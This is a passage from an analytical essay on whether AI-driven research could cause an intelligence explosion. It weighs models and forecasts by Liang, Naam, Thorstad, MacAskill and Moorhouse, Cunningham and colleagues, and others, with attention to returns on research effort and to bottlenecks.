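People may be a bottleneck too. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI agent cannot predict what the person wants and has to be told. The person's total effort is:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The other three terms are the human effort per decision needed to check the agent's output, correct it and divide up the work. If the terms in brackets add up to 0.2, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 200 units of human effort, and one with 2,000 takes 400. A better agent lowers the 0.2, but doubling the number of decisions still doubles the effort unless all four terms fall to zero.

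Liang describes this step as essentially bookkeeping, because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper is unusually clear about where each one could fail:

| Assumption | Where it breaks |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions |
| A decision is either novel or routine | An agent may get a partly familiar decision right 70 per cent of the time |
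| Checking takes effort in proportion to output | Automatic tests and proof checkers can do most of it |
| People know what they want and tell the agent | In exploratory work they find out as they go, and an autonomous AI system might need no instructions |
| The agent does not learn during the task | An agent that learns as it works needs less and less instruction |

Liang thinks the last assumption is the most likely to fail eventually. In a task with 5,000 decisions, of which a fixed 30 per cent are novel, a person must specify 1,500. If the agent learned so well that the chance of a decision being novel fell to a half at the second decision, a third at the third, and so on, the person would need to specify only about nine.

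The fourth assumption matters more for self-improvement. The model describes an assistant that carries out someone's wishes, so ν measures how hard those wishes are to predict, not how original an idea is. The model fits current research agents fairly well, since people choose most of the problems these agents work on. But it cannot show that AI systems will never choose their own problems.

Liang's separate claim that insights have to come one after another seems right for ideas that depend on earlier results, since nobody could have improved the Transformer before it existed. The claim seems weaker when a field has many possible routes to the next idea, because a thousand independent attempts may find one sooner than a single attempt would. But the attempts have to be different, and most of Claude's ideas in the 2024 study were duplicates.

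If a tenth of scientific work is serial insight that AI cannot speed up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to tenfold. Liang points out that this would fit the forecast by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. The one-tenth figure is an illustration, though, and nobody has measured the actual share.

### Whether design gets harder faster than designers get smarter

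Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made a more general objection in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014). He argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence. Suppose the work required is proportional to the square of the intelligence, and a team with an intelligence of 1 can design its equal in a year. A system with an intelligence of 2 does twice as much work in a year, which is only enough to design a mind with an intelligence of √2 (about 1.4), or about 70 per cent of its own.

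Naam's example assumes that the system starts from nothing and stops after a year. If it can build on its own design, it will keep improving, but without speeding up. In general, if the work rises as intelligence to the power k, then r in the growth equation is 2 − k. The example has k = 2 and r = 0, so intelligence rises by the same amount every year. An explosion requires k to be less than 1.

Naam's argument is therefore a claim about the value of r, which his example does not establish. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Ord points out that there is no agreed scale on which one system is twice as intelligent as another, and that the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another.

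The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied to arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Proofs that a problem is very hard usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while a designer can accept an approximate solution or switch to an easier problem. AI systems can also use more computers and make copies of themselves, and a small advantage can be decisive in a competition. These are good reasons to think that AI could become much more powerful than people even if design gets harder, but they do not show that its progress would accelerate.

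### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people. He begins by arguing that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs strong evidence, because it is rare.

He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s drug companies developed more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation, and by the 2000s they developed fewer than one. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

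The chip example supports Thorstad's case less than it seems to. An 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density. If chips had done all the research themselves, and if research had grown in proportion to chip density, that would have been more than enough for acceleration. The drug example supports Thorstad much better. Acceleration depends on whether β is larger than λ, and this differs between fields.

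Two further objections are bottlenecks, as in Frey's weakest-link argument, and physical limits, since chips cannot keep shrinking or using more energy indefinitely. These objections are strong against endless growth but weaker against a shorter burst, because AI may still be far from any ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rough estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a human brain does.

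Finally, Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. Ord's point about scales applies here, because chess ratings are logarithmic and every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much a better system speeds up research, which is what matters for this question.

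Thorstad makes a good case against assuming a long intelligence explosion. Even if he is right, AI could still make several years of progress in a few months before slowing down, which is what worries Chan and colleagues.

### The case for a century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This is a claim about technology in general, so it requires the broad version of premise 2. Their argument has five main steps:

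1. The total research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent.
2. AI research effort will probably match that of all human researchers within two decades.
3. It will keep growing quickly for at least a decade after that, by fivefold a year on a conservative estimate.
4. A century of progress in a decade would require roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade.
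5. Physical experiments and equipment will not slow research enough to prevent this.

The 25-fold figure in the first step combines a tenfold yearly improvement in the cost of running AI systems with 2.5 times as much computing. It refers to the number of copies of a system that developers could run, so it measures insight only if the copies have different and useful ideas. The second step is a judgement based mostly on benchmarks, and the authors accept that real research is messier. The third step assumes that progress slows considerably but continues. At fivefold a year, research effort would grow about ten-million-fold in a decade.

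For the fourth step, they use values for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Because some effort is duplicated, making progress ten times as fast requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade. Multiplying the two factors gives about 620.

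With the same values, the growth equation gives r = −0.65, so technology in general would not grow explosively through its own feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not depend on that feedback, because they expect the growth in research effort to come from AI and the computing that runs it. That growth could be enormous even while new drugs and engines got steadily harder to invent.

Ten million is far more than 620, but much of the argument's apparent room for error depends on the shape of the equation. In a footnote, the authors consider a version in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because most of what remains has to wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast. That version doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and the authors admit that the case is no longer clear once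 it does.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. It uses a formula to account for physical work, in which thinking makes up 70 per cent of research effort and equipment the rest, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking cannot always do that, Amdahl's law applies. A tenfold speed-up is then possible only if less than a tenth of the work cannot be sped up. If a fifth of the work cannot be sped up, a decade would bring at most half a century of progress.

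MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest extremely well, while robots carried out more of them. They add that fast progress in mathematics and computing could raise the average rate of progress even if medicine made none. A high average would be less useful to a patient waiting for a drug. It might not help the economy much either, because a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of what people spend. Their conclusion is quite plausible for software and some of science, but much less secure for technologies that people have to build and test.

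### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI's contribution to AI research is already large enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. This means that progress keeps speeding up without any increase in people or computing. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to be greater than 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have been tripling every year, so the return is about 1.
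- The second number is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, increases research effort.
- The third is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. They put it at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

For the product to exceed 1, each point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, just enough to keep the next doubling of efficiency from taking longer.

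They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A figure of 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

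This suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but better data could easily change the result. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4 per cent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall below 8 per cent, and the current 9 per cent would be enough. The benefit per point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current benefit.

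In a METR (2026) note, two of the co-authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a product above 1 would not guarantee such an acceleration, because the numbers can change as AI improves. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and write that such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

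Acceleration could also be limited to a narrow range of abilities. An AI system might become extremely good at making AI training more efficient, a task with measurable results, without getting much better at having major new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. But they add that a narrow system might discover a much better way for AI to learn, which could improve everything else.

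### What forecasters were asked

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are hard to compare because they answer different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked about an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those asked gave the argument at least roughly an even chance of being broadly correct. The question was about technology in general and assumed that AI could do the research.

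Cunningham and colleagues report a pilot study on a narrower question, which METR published in August 2025. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. Both groups answered before most of the advances of 2026, so they might give higher figures now.

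In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. His forecast is about ability, not speed. If β is larger than λ, AI systems could do all the work of building their successors while progress slowed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is bolder about speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

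In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues consider what would follow if automating AI research caused an explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI can automate research projects that take several months by mid-2028. Its model uses the same λ and β as the growth equation, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* notes that Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

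The paper's 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, who have warned about advanced AI for years, and Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Clark and Pachocki know more than outsiders about how much research AI already does at their companies, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. Their agreement with prominent critics of the industry is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it adds no new measurement of λ or β. The companies could help provide one by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour.
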